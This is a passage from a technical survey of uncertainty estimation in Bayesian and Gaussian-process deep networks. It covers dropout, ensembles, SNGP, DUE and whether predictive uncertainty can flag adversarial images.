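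Dropout is convenient, but it restricts the form the uncertainty can take. In a linear unit with inputs $x_j$, weights $m_j$ and a probability $p$ of keeping each input, the variance of the output is $p(1-p)\sum_j m_j^2 x_j^2$. With $p$ fixed, more data can reduce this variance only by making the weights smaller, however precisely the data determine them. The modes of the dropout distribution, which Gal and Ghahramani describe as highly multi-modal, are versions of one trained network with some units removed, and they need not match the separate solutions that HMC finds.

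The name also covers quite different models. In *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the dropout baseline has a single dropout layer just before the output, so all 25 passes use the same features. In a network with dropout in every layer, the features can also vary between passes.

Li and Gal kept the dropout distribution and changed the divergence. The alpha-divergence family includes both columns of the table above. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the divergence of variational inference, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the reverse, which favours covering every peak. Their training loss makes $K$ dropout passes for each example and, up to a constant, equals

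$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_n \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(-\alpha\, \ell_{nk}\big) + \text{weight decay},$$

where $\ell_{nk}$ is the ordinary loss on example $n$ in pass $k$. Suppose that two passes give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss for this example is 1.20 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $\alpha = 1$. Two passes that both gave 0.5 would cost 0.69 at any $\alpha$. Variational inference thus punishes disagreement between passes, while at $\alpha = 1$ only the average matters, and more disagreement can survive training. Li and Gal regard $\alpha = 0.5$ as a good balance. The price is $K$ passes per example during training as well as several at test time.

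### Function-space variational inference

The methods above compare distributions over weights, although only the functions matter for prediction. Very different weights can give the same function, and a harmless-looking prior over weights can imply strange functions. Function-space variational inference moves the comparison to the functions themselves and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big].$$

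This lets us specify high uncertainty away from the data directly, by choosing a prior over functions that has it. The second term has no exact form for a neural network, so practitioners linearise the network around its current weights and compare the two distributions at a limited set of inputs. The prior then has little direct influence on regions far from these inputs. Feng and colleagues, including Rudner, who developed the method, rate it as state of the art for predictive uncertainty in computer vision.

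### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at a peak of the posterior, as it does for GP classifiers. For a neural network, this means training as usual, then measuring how fast the loss rises in each direction around the trained weights. After training, *Ribbon* (2026) builds the curvature matrix, makes predictions by sampling or by linearising the network, and summarises the results.

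A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, so practical versions simplify it, often by treating only the last layer as random. The Gaussian approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, and *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) warns that it may not match the real posterior even near that peak.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. It makes predictions by the same procedure, using its members in place of weight samples. This training does not ensure that the members are a fair sample from a posterior, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, consider them a valid approximation to one only in special cases. Each member contributes a single point and gives no information about the spread around it.

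Unlike the single-peak methods, an ensemble can cover more than one peak, because different starting points usually lead to different solutions. In the two-peak example, an ensemble with members at both peaks would recover all of the mutual information that variational inference missed. Training and running five members takes five times as much computation as one network.

### How close the approximations come

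Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples as a reference for methods that need less computation on CIFAR-10. Total variation in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the test images. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is related to HMC but needs less computation. It estimates gradients from small batches and skips the accept-or-reject step.

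| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain, compared with two others | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Mean-field inference, which is Bayesian by design, was further from HMC than the ensemble. Single networks, ensembles and mean-field inference also gave more confident predictions than HMC, while SGLD was slightly less confident. The same architecture trained on the same images can therefore produce different entropies for the same picture, depending on the inference method. The comparison left out Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, so it doesn't show how close dropout, which several of the early adversarial studies used, comes to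 the true posterior.

More recent work has made sampling feasible for larger networks. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network of 76,106 weights. It scored each method by the average log probability of the correct label. The typical probabilities below are the exponentials of those averages, which are the geometric means of the probabilities.

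| Method | Accuracy | Average log probability | Typical probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 78.5% | −1.67 | 0.19 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.3% | −0.84 | 0.43 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 networks | 82.2% | −0.53 | 0.59 |
| Sampling from 10 starting points | 82.7% | −0.51 | 0.60 |

Sampling took only about 25% more computing than the ensemble, but improved on it very little. On two small tabular datasets, it took 8 and 12 times as long per member. The low Laplace score alone doesn't show whether the cause was doubt about correct answers or confidence in wrong ones.

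Sommer and Rügamer, who also co-wrote that comparison, argue that sampling is about to replace the optimisation-based methods. They cite a network of 11.2 million weights on which sampling slightly outperformed an ensemble. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale, and that prediction with a modern sampled network can require up to 1,000 times the computing resources needed with a single network, even when the passes run in parallel.

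*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) measured the KL divergence between several variational approximations and the true posterior, on regression data drawn from the model's own prior. Every approximation got worse as the noise in the data shrank, including those that model correlations between weights. Benchmark images with clean labels also have little noise, so the problem may well carry over to classification.

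*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compared averaging samples from a variational posterior with using its mean alone on 170 tabular classification datasets. For the smallest model, 64 samples gave an accuracy of 80.72% and the mean gave 80.73%, and averaging never improved the log probability of the correct label. This would be expected if the samples were slightly noisy copies of one solution, in which case one could learn little about other solutions from their mutual information.

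### Very wide networks

The prior over functions of a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer can become a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. The network's output is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights are independent under the prior and the output weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ units, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian as $M$ grows, as a Gaussian process requires. Gal and Ghahramani credit the result to Neal and Williams in the 1990s and caution that properties of the Gaussian process do not easily carry over to finite networks. The limit also doesn't make the predicted probability return to one half far from the data, as it does with an RBF kernel. With S-shaped hidden units, the limit gives the neural-network kernel that Rasmussen and Williams describe.

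## How does a Gaussian process output layer give a deep network its uncertainty?

A GP hybrid replaces the last layer of a deep network with a GP classifier, which works on the network's features instead of the raw pixels. The GP computes its uncertainty from distances between these features, which are more meaningful than distances between pixels, and each prediction takes only one pass through the network. Most hybrids use a single setting of the network's weights, so they can flag an unusual input only if its features are also unusual.

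### The deep kernel

If $g(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for input $x$, the deep kernel is an ordinary kernel applied to the features:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(g(x), g(x')\big).$$

The formulas for the latent mean and variance stay the same. If the network gives a vertical stroke and its shifted copy nearly the same features, their kernel value is close to 1, unlike with the RBF kernel on raw pixels.

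In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2008), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained an early deep network with a GP output layer to estimate how far a photographed face was rotated. They trained the network on 12,000 unlabelled face patches, fitted a GP to its features on a smaller labelled set, then passed the GP's gradients back through the network to adjust its weights. With 1,000 labels, the typical error was 16.3 degrees for a GP on raw pixels, 11.2 for a GP on the network's initial features and 6.4 after the adjustment. The computation still grew with the cube of the number of labelled examples.

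Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) gave the approach its usual name in *Deep Kernel Learning*. They treated the network's weights as extra kernel parameters and trained all the parameters together on the marginal likelihood. Placing inducing points on a regular grid made the computation proportional to the number of training examples. On a regression dataset of 40,000 examples, the error was 0.34 for a GP with an RBF kernel, 0.11 for a neural network and 0.05 for the two combined. Gains over the network alone were much smaller on most of the other datasets. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) extended the method to classification by applying separate GPs to subsets of the features, mixing their outputs and passing the result through a softmax.

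### The GPDNN

*Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) introduced the GPDNN, the GP hybrid most relevant to adversarial examples. The MNIST version has two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and two fully connected layers that reduce the result to 100 features. The GP output layer has ten latent functions, one per class, and each takes all 100 features as input. Its kernel is the sum of an RBF kernel and a white-noise kernel, which adds independent noise to every class score. The layer has 100 inducing points.

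Training maximises the same variational bound as sparse GP classification. The gradient passes through the GP formulas, including the matrix factorisation, into the convolutional layers, so each batch of 250 images updates the network, the kernel and the inducing points together.

In place of a softmax, the GPDNN uses the robustmax likelihood. For $C$ classes with scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$,

$$p(y = c \mid f) = \begin{cases} 1-\beta & \text{if } f_c \text{ is the largest score,} \\ \beta/(C-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

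For fixed scores this is a step function, which has no useful gradient. But the GP gives each score a Gaussian distribution with mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$, so the probability $P_c$ that class $c$ has the largest score changes smoothly:

$$P_c = \int \mathcal{N}(f \mid m_c, v_c) \prod_{j \neq c} \Phi\!\left(\frac{f - m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}\right) df, \qquad p(y=c \mid x) = (1-\beta)\,P_c + \frac{\beta}{C-1}\,(1-P_c).$$

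The integral is one-dimensional, so it takes little computation. If two classes have means that differ by 3, $P_c$ for the class with the higher mean is almost exactly 1 when both variances are 0.1, but 0.77 when both are 8. With ten classes, if all the scores return to the same prior, each class gets a probability of 0.1.

Under the second formula, no class can have a probability below $\beta/(C-1)$. Bradshaw and colleagues usually set $\beta = 0.001$, so with ten classes the minimum is $0.001/9 = 0.00011$, and the log likelihood of an example can't fall below $\log 0.00011 = -9.1$. In some CIFAR-10 experiments they learned $\beta$ during training, and it settled at around 0.04, which raised the minimum log likelihood to −5.4.

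The constant also sets a minimum predictive entropy. Even if $P_c = 1$ for one class, the entropy is 0.010 nats with $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.256 nats with $\beta = 0.04$. A GPDNN with a learnt $\beta$ therefore has noticeable entropy on every image, clean or attacked. Its entropy on adversarial examples should be compared with its own entropy on clean images rather than another model's, because the other model has a different minimum.

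The floor can also inflate the model's log likelihood on unfamiliar data. Bradshaw and colleagues tested MNIST-trained models on Semeion, a set of handwritten digits that sometimes reach the image border. The plain network classified 25% of the digits correctly, with an average log likelihood of −9.6. The GPDNN classified 32% correctly, with an average of −2.8. At that accuracy, a GPDNN that was fully confident about every digit would have scored about −6.2, so the floor explains only part of the improvement. The rest comes from less confident predictions. A model that gave every class a probability of 0.1 would have scored higher than both, at −2.3.

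For CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues used a DenseNet, a 40-layer network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They couldn't train the GP version from random weights, so they first trained the network with a softmax for 225 or 300 passes through the data, then switched to a GP layer with 25 features and 80 inducing points. They did train a shallower CIFAR-10 network with 50 features from scratch. It misclassified 22.3% of the test images, compared with 23.1% for the same network with a softmax, but its log likelihood was worse (−1.61 against −1.24) because it was overconfident in its errors. Learning $\beta$ improved the log likelihood to −1.09.

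### Overfitting through the marginal likelihood

Wilson and colleagues expected the marginal likelihood to control the model's complexity without regularisation. This works well for a kernel with a few parameters, but Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk showed in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) that it can fail when the kernel contains a whole network.

Their argument starts from GP regression, where the marginal likelihood has a closed form. Write the covariance of the noisy training outputs as $\sigma_f^2 A$, where $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance and $A$ contains the correlations and the relative noise. Up to a constant,

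$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \frac12 \log\big|\sigma_f^2 A\big|.$$

The first term measures the fit to the data and the second penalises complexity. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives $\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y} = N\sigma_f^2$, so at the optimum the first term equals $-N/2$ for any kernel. The objective values of two trained kernels can therefore differ only in the penalty, which the network can reduce by making the training points more correlated.

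For two training points with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the penalty $\tfrac12\log|\sigma_f^2 A|$ is 0.10 if the points are uncorrelated and −0.74 if their correlation is 0.99. Moving their features together can therefore lower the penalty by 0.83 nats, and it doesn't worsen the fit if the outputs at the two points are similar. A network can pull chosen points together while keeping others apart, whereas an ordinary RBF kernel can increase correlations only by lengthening its length-scale, which smooths the function everywhere.

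On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, Ober and colleagues found that the deep kernel gave a jagged fit and extrapolated wildly. A plain network with the same layers overfitted less. Sampling the network's weights with HMC, instead of using one fixed set of values, removed the overfitting.

The derivation covers only regression, but the variational bound for classification has a similar penalty inside its KL term. When Ober and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common residual network, from scratch on CIFAR-10, the GP version reached 63% accuracy and the softmax version 79%. Starting from a trained softmax network closed the gap, as Bradshaw and colleagues had found with their DenseNet. The average log likelihood on test images then depended on the batch size.

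| Output layer and training | Batches of 100 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, trained further | −2.30 | −2.88 |
| GP, network frozen | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| GP, network trained with it | −1.13 | −1.45 |

Small batches add noise to the gradients, which seems to protect the model from overfitting. With less noise, training the network on the GP's objective did worse than leaving the network unchanged. This overfitting reduced the benefit of the GP layer, but both GP versions still did much better than the softmax. With batches of 100, their average log likelihood on the images they got wrong was about −5, better than the softmax's −9.5 but far below the −2.3 of a uniform guess. Both therefore still made many ordinary mistakes with high confidence.

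### Feature collapse

A GP layer computes the same mean and variance for any two inputs with the same features. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar image to the features of a training image, so the latent variance is low however far apart the two images are in input space.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrated it with two classes of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both classes landed on top of one of them. The labels don't prevent this, because the network needs to keep only the information that separates the classes. The complexity penalty also encourages it by rewarding features that lie close together. van Amersfoort and colleagues considered the DenseNet version of the GPDNN especially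 exposed, because it compresses each image to 25 features.

The usual remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. Formally, it should satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition, with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|g(x) - g(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound limits how far a small change to the input can move the features.

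Residual networks make both bounds easy to get. Each residual block adds a correction $r(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as the input does, with $\alpha < 1$, the block multiplies distances between inputs by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. Spectral normalisation keeps $\alpha$ down by limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it estimates each matrix's largest singular value and scales the matrix down if that value exceeds a chosen limit.

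The guarantee is weak for a deep network because the factors multiply. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, two inputs at distance 1 could have features anywhere between 0.0002 and 130 apart. The limits used in practice are also too loose for the theorem to apply. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 3, the smallest that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses 6 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Spectral normalisation at these settings discourages collapse but doesn't rule it out.

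### SNGP step by step

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with a GP layer that takes little compute to train. Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). Their later paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), explains that they wanted a practical layer whose variance grows with distance from the training data, rather than a closer approximation to the exact GP posterior.

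1. The network computes the features $h = g(x)$. A fixed random layer then turns them into $D = 1024$ cosines, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b)$. The entries of $W$ are standard Gaussian draws and those of $b$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Averaged over these draws, the product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is exactly the RBF kernel $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$.
2. The score of class $k$ is $\phi(x)^\top\beta_k$, with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights $\beta_k$. The GP has now become a Bayesian linear model with 1,024 weights per class.
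3. Ordinary gradient descent trains the network and the $\beta_k$ on the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\|\beta\|^2$, with spectral normalisation after each step.
4. In the final pass through the data, a Laplace approximation gives the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the weights:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^N p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the trained model gives class $k$ for training example $i$.

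5. For a new input, the score of class $k$ has mean $\phi^\top\beta_k$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma_k\,\phi$. The final probabilities are the average of the softmax over this Gaussian.

Liu and colleagues computed the average from ten samples. These came from the last layer alone, so they needed no further passes through the network. One CIFAR-10 prediction took 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 for the plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the later default is a formula that shrinks the scores as the variance grows, much as the probit formula does for two classes.

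Because of the weight $p(1-p)$ in the fourth step, a network that fits its training data almost perfectly keeps a high variance even on familiar images. Suppose 5,000 training images share one feature vector $\phi$ of length 1. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99, their variance falls from the prior value of 1 to $1/(1 + 5000 \times 0.0099) = 0.02$. If it gives them 0.9999, the variance falls only to 0.67. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes SNGP with a formula that omits the weights, which would give about 0.0002 in both cases. SNGP variances reported in different papers may therefore be on very different scales.

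### Random features or inducing points

DUE, proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, keeps the distance constraint but uses inducing points, as the GPDNN does. The GP works directly on the 640 features of a wide residual network, without compressing them to 25, and the whole model trains from scratch. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and one pass through the data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the softmax network. DUE also learns a constant prior mean for each class, so its predictions far from the data need not be exactly uniform.

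DUE returns to inducing points because a fixed number of random features gives a model a fixed number of weights. Enough data can determine all of them, and the variance then shrinks everywhere, including where there is no data. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between training points was large with 1,000 examples and almost disappeared with a million, while DUE's stayed about the same.

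### How much the constraint helps

van Amersfoort and colleagues measured how well predictive entropy separates CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. Without the constraint, the AUC was 0.50 for stochastic variational deep kernel learning and 0.88 for the GPDNN. With it, both reached 0.96. However, the unconstrained models used an older architecture, VGG-19, and the constrained ones a wide residual network. The same residual network with a plain softmax already scored 0.93, so much of the improvement may come from the architecture. SNGP scored 0.94 and an ensemble of five 0.97.

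Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for every model. They measured how well each model detected images from two other datasets by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Their uncertainty measure is based on the overall size of the class scores, not on predictive entropy.

| Model | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
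|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 0.964 | 0.888 |

CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement there came from the GP layer, and the constraint added less than the VGG comparison suggests. All these tests use images from a different dataset, and those images differ far more from the training data than an adversarial example differs from its original image.

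### Bayesian linear last layers

A simpler alternative keeps the network's linear output layer and puts a posterior on its weights. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) traces this approach back to at least 2010. Ober and colleagues point out that it is the same as a deep kernel with a linear base kernel, so it shares that kernel's weakness: scaling up a familiar feature vector makes the prediction more confident.

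A linear layer can still become less certain when features change in a new direction. For example, a two-class model with a latent mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 at a familiar input gives a probability of 0.97. Suppose a vector of length 3 is added to the input's features, at right angles to every feature vector in the training data. The training data don't constrain the weights in that direction, so with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, the variance rises to 9.1 while the mean stays at 2. The probability drops to 0.74. With an RBF kernel, a large enough change would also pull the mean back towards the prior.

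Bradshaw and colleagues compared the two kernels on MNIST. The error rates were similar, but the RBF layer had the better log likelihood. They thought this might be because the RBF layer was less confident when it was wrong.

Neither type of layer accounts for uncertainty in the network below it. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that SNGP captures only part of the model uncertainty, leaving out uncertainty about the network's weights. Mutual information from such a layer therefore measures how much sampled output layers disagree on one fixed set of features. If those features are misleading, every sampled output layer receives the same misleading input.

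It is still unclear whether the lower layers need a Bayesian treatment. Bradshaw and colleagues cited an argument that the lower layers of an image network are mostly simple edge and corner detectors and may gain little from it. *BMDS-Net* (2026), a large model for outlining brain tumours in scans, supports treating only the last layer. With only its final layer Bayesian, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0037, close to the 0.0035 of a three-model ensemble. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) supports treating the lower layers too. It applied a Bayesian approximation throughout a fine-tuned language model, then removed it from one quarter of the layers at a time. The earliest quarter mattered most for calibration. Both results concern calibration on ordinary inputs, not adversarial ones.

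## Why might uncertainty rise on adversarial examples, and why might it not?

Uncertainty might rise on adversarial examples mainly because they may lie away from the training data, where a good posterior should give uncertain predictions. Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, on or near a thin set called the data manifold. Almost any random setting of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, for example, looks like static. Training fixes a classifier's output on the manifold but constrains it very little elsewhere, so two functions that agree on every digit can differ a short distance away. If an attack pushes an image off the manifold, functions sampled from the posterior should give different predictions for it, and their average should move towards uniform.

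The argument fails if the attack can find errors on the data manifold. It also fails if the posterior is confident where there is no data, or if the uncertainty grows too slowly to matter within the perturbation budget.

### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned the argument into a theorem. They call a two-class prediction confident if the probability of class 1 is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, and suggest $\tau = 0.1$. An adversarial example, in their definition, needs a confident prediction. It is either a small change that takes the model from one confident label to another, or a meaningless "garbage" image far from the data that still gets a confident label. The theorem rules out both kinds under four conditions:

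- No training input appears with two different labels.
- Every network in the posterior gives the correct label of every training input a probability of exactly 1.
- The networks are invariant to every transformation that preserves the label, such as small shifts of a digit. The training set then effectively contains all the transformed copies too.
- Each training input has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident, and outside all the balls the mutual information is above $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

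Inside a ball, the model confidently predicts the label of the training input at the centre. Outside the balls, the mutual information is above $H(0.1) = 0.325$ nats. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so the probability of class 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the model is not confident. Therefore, no prediction can be both confident and wrong.

The theorem depends mostly on the last condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove that any model satisfies the conditions. The theorem also allows a wrong label with a predicted probability of 0.85, so it guarantees that a system can reject attacked images but not that it will classify them correctly.

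Without the invariance condition, a model could trivially avoid confident mistakes by classifying only its training images and rejecting everything else. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two concentric spheres, one for each class. An ideal Bayesian network without built-in symmetries would reject nearly every new point on the spheres, but a rotation-invariant one would need only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others.

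Practical networks fail all four conditions to some degree. Some MNIST digits are ambiguous, and a softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly 1. Nobody has a complete list of the transformations that preserve a photograph's label, which is why Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, doubted that anyone could check the conditions in practice. Gal and Smith considered the last condition the main difficulty. They found "holes" in the uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout on a two-dimensional map of digit images, regions far from the data where the mutual information was close to zero. A network sampled with HMC had no holes on the same map.

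They also tested HMC on synthetic 0s, 1s and 4s, drawn from a generative model trained on MNIST so that they could calculate each image's probability density. Gradient attacks on an ordinary network lowered the density of the images on average, as the off-distribution argument requires, and the HMC network's mutual information was higher where the density was lower. They then attacked both networks with an iterative method that uses momentum, and compared it with random noise of the same size.

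| Network and budget | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary network, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary network, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger budget, the ordinary network's predictions were almost always wrong but had near-total confidence, while the HMC network's predictions were uncertain. But noise raised the HMC network's entropy nearly as much as the attack did, so an entropy threshold would have rejected noisy digits along with attacked ones. The attack was also fairly weak, because each step followed the gradient of one newly sampled network rather than that of the averaged prediction.

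### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The off-distribution argument doesn't apply to an attack that stays on the data manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduced the two-sphere problem to study this case. It proved that if a model misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a typical point lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of an error. For a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.045. Because the errors are also on the sphere, their position doesn't distinguish them from the data.

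Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, asked whether Bayesian inference would make a model uncertain about such errors. They trained logistic regression on the squared coordinates of 1,000 points in 500 dimensions. (Carbone and colleagues later described the experiment as one on Bayesian neural networks with HMC, but it used neither.) The labels contain no noise, so any uncertainty must be epistemic. For each method, Bekasov and Murray searched the spheres for the point where the model's probability for the wrong class was highest.

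| Method | Average probability of the correct class, ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class found |
|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Sampling (MCMC) | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Sampling, prior suited to the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 |

The single fit made fewer than one error in 100,000 ordinary points, yet the search found points that it misclassified with near certainty. Sampling from the posterior reduced the highest wrong-class probability the search found to 0.558. That point was still misclassified, but with an entropy of 0.686 nats, close to the maximum. Some of the remaining error was specific to the 1,000 samples under attack. With a fresh set of samples, the wrong class got a probability of 0.205 at the points the search had found.

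A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, hardly helped, and adversarial points crafted against it also fooled a second ensemble. The Laplace approximation gave high uncertainty on the adversarial points only because it gave high uncertainty on all inputs.

These results depended on whether plausible settings of the weights disagreed, not on distance from the training data. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to one another, so the ordinary test points were also far from every training point, yet sampling still gave confident classifications for them. In the last row of the table, a prior that let the weights share a common mean, as the spheres' symmetry suggests, eliminated the errors, which supports Gal and Smith's invariance condition. Bekasov and Murray chose that prior because they knew the answer was a sphere, and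 nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs.

### How far a Gaussian process has to move

A GP with an RBF kernel lets one calculate how quickly uncertainty grows. Take a prior variance of 1 and a single training input with no noise in its score. At a distance $d$ from that input, the kernel value is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, and the latent variance is 1 minus its square:

$$v(d) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

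The variance is 0.01 at a distance of $0.1\ell$, 0.63 at $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. An attack that moves the image a tenth of a length-scale therefore barely raises the variance, while one that moves it two length-scales raises the variance almost to its prior value.

Comparing these distances with the usual perturbation budgets requires converting the budgets from $L_\infty$ to $L_2$. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$, the change has $L_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.3, this is $0.3\sqrt{784} = 8.4$. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ values, so its budget of 8/255 allows a length of only 1.74. The table gives the resulting variance for three length-scales.

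| Dataset and budget | $L_2$ length | $\ell = 2$ | $\ell = 5$ | $\ell = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

These lengths are upper limits, because most pixels in an MNIST image are already black and the attack can't darken them.

The same attack can thus be obvious or undetectable depending on $\ell$. A shorter length-scale raises the variance of attacked images, but it also raises the variance of clean test images, because they too lie some distance from the training data. Suppose $\ell = 10$ and a clean image is 6 units from the only training image nearby. Its variance is 0.30. A CIFAR-sized change at right angles to that gap raises the variance only to 0.32, while an MNIST-sized change in the same direction raises it to 0.66. An attack stands out only if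 it is large compared with the ordinary gaps between images, so detection should be easier on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

The direction of the change matters as much as its length. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace and the attacker starts from a point in it with latent mean $m$ and variance $v$, then moves a distance $h$ at right angles to the subspace. Every squared distance to a training input grows by $h^2$, so every kernel value shrinks by the same factor $c = \exp(-h^2/2\ell^2)$. The new mean and variance are

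$$m' = c\,m, \qquad v' = 1 - c^2(1 - v).$$

The mean shrinks but keeps its sign, so no change in this direction, however large, can alter the label. With $m = 2$, $v = 0.1$ and $h = \ell$, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.97 to 0.83, which illustrates the off-distribution argument.

By contrast, when a change moves an input towards another class, the variance can rise and then fall. For two training inputs $2\ell$ apart with scores of 2 and −2, the variance on the straight line between them peaks at 0.35 at the midpoint, where the predicted probability is 0.5. Three quarters of the way to the second input, the variance has fallen to 0.18 and the model gives the second class a probability of 0.88. At the second input, the variance is zero. An attacker who can make a large enough change can therefore move an input past the uncertain region to where the variance is low again.

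### Confident features and networks that agree

In a GP hybrid, a small change in pixels can move the features a long way. Suppose two classes form clusters 10 units apart in feature space, and the network stretches changes in one direction sixfold. A perturbation in that direction at the CIFAR-10 budget of 1.74 then moves the features by 10.4, into the middle of the other cluster. The GP layer has plenty of training data there, so it gives the wrong label with low variance. Feature collapse leads to the same confident error, but by removing differences between images rather than exaggerating one.

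The bi-Lipschitz condition of SNGP and DUE offers limited protection. A tight upper bound on how far features can move when the pixels change would block the attack, but the bounds used in practice are too loose. A strong lower bound would keep the attacked image's features some distance from those of the other class's training images, because the pixels differ. But it would also keep the features of ordinary test images of that class at a distance, so their variance would rise too.

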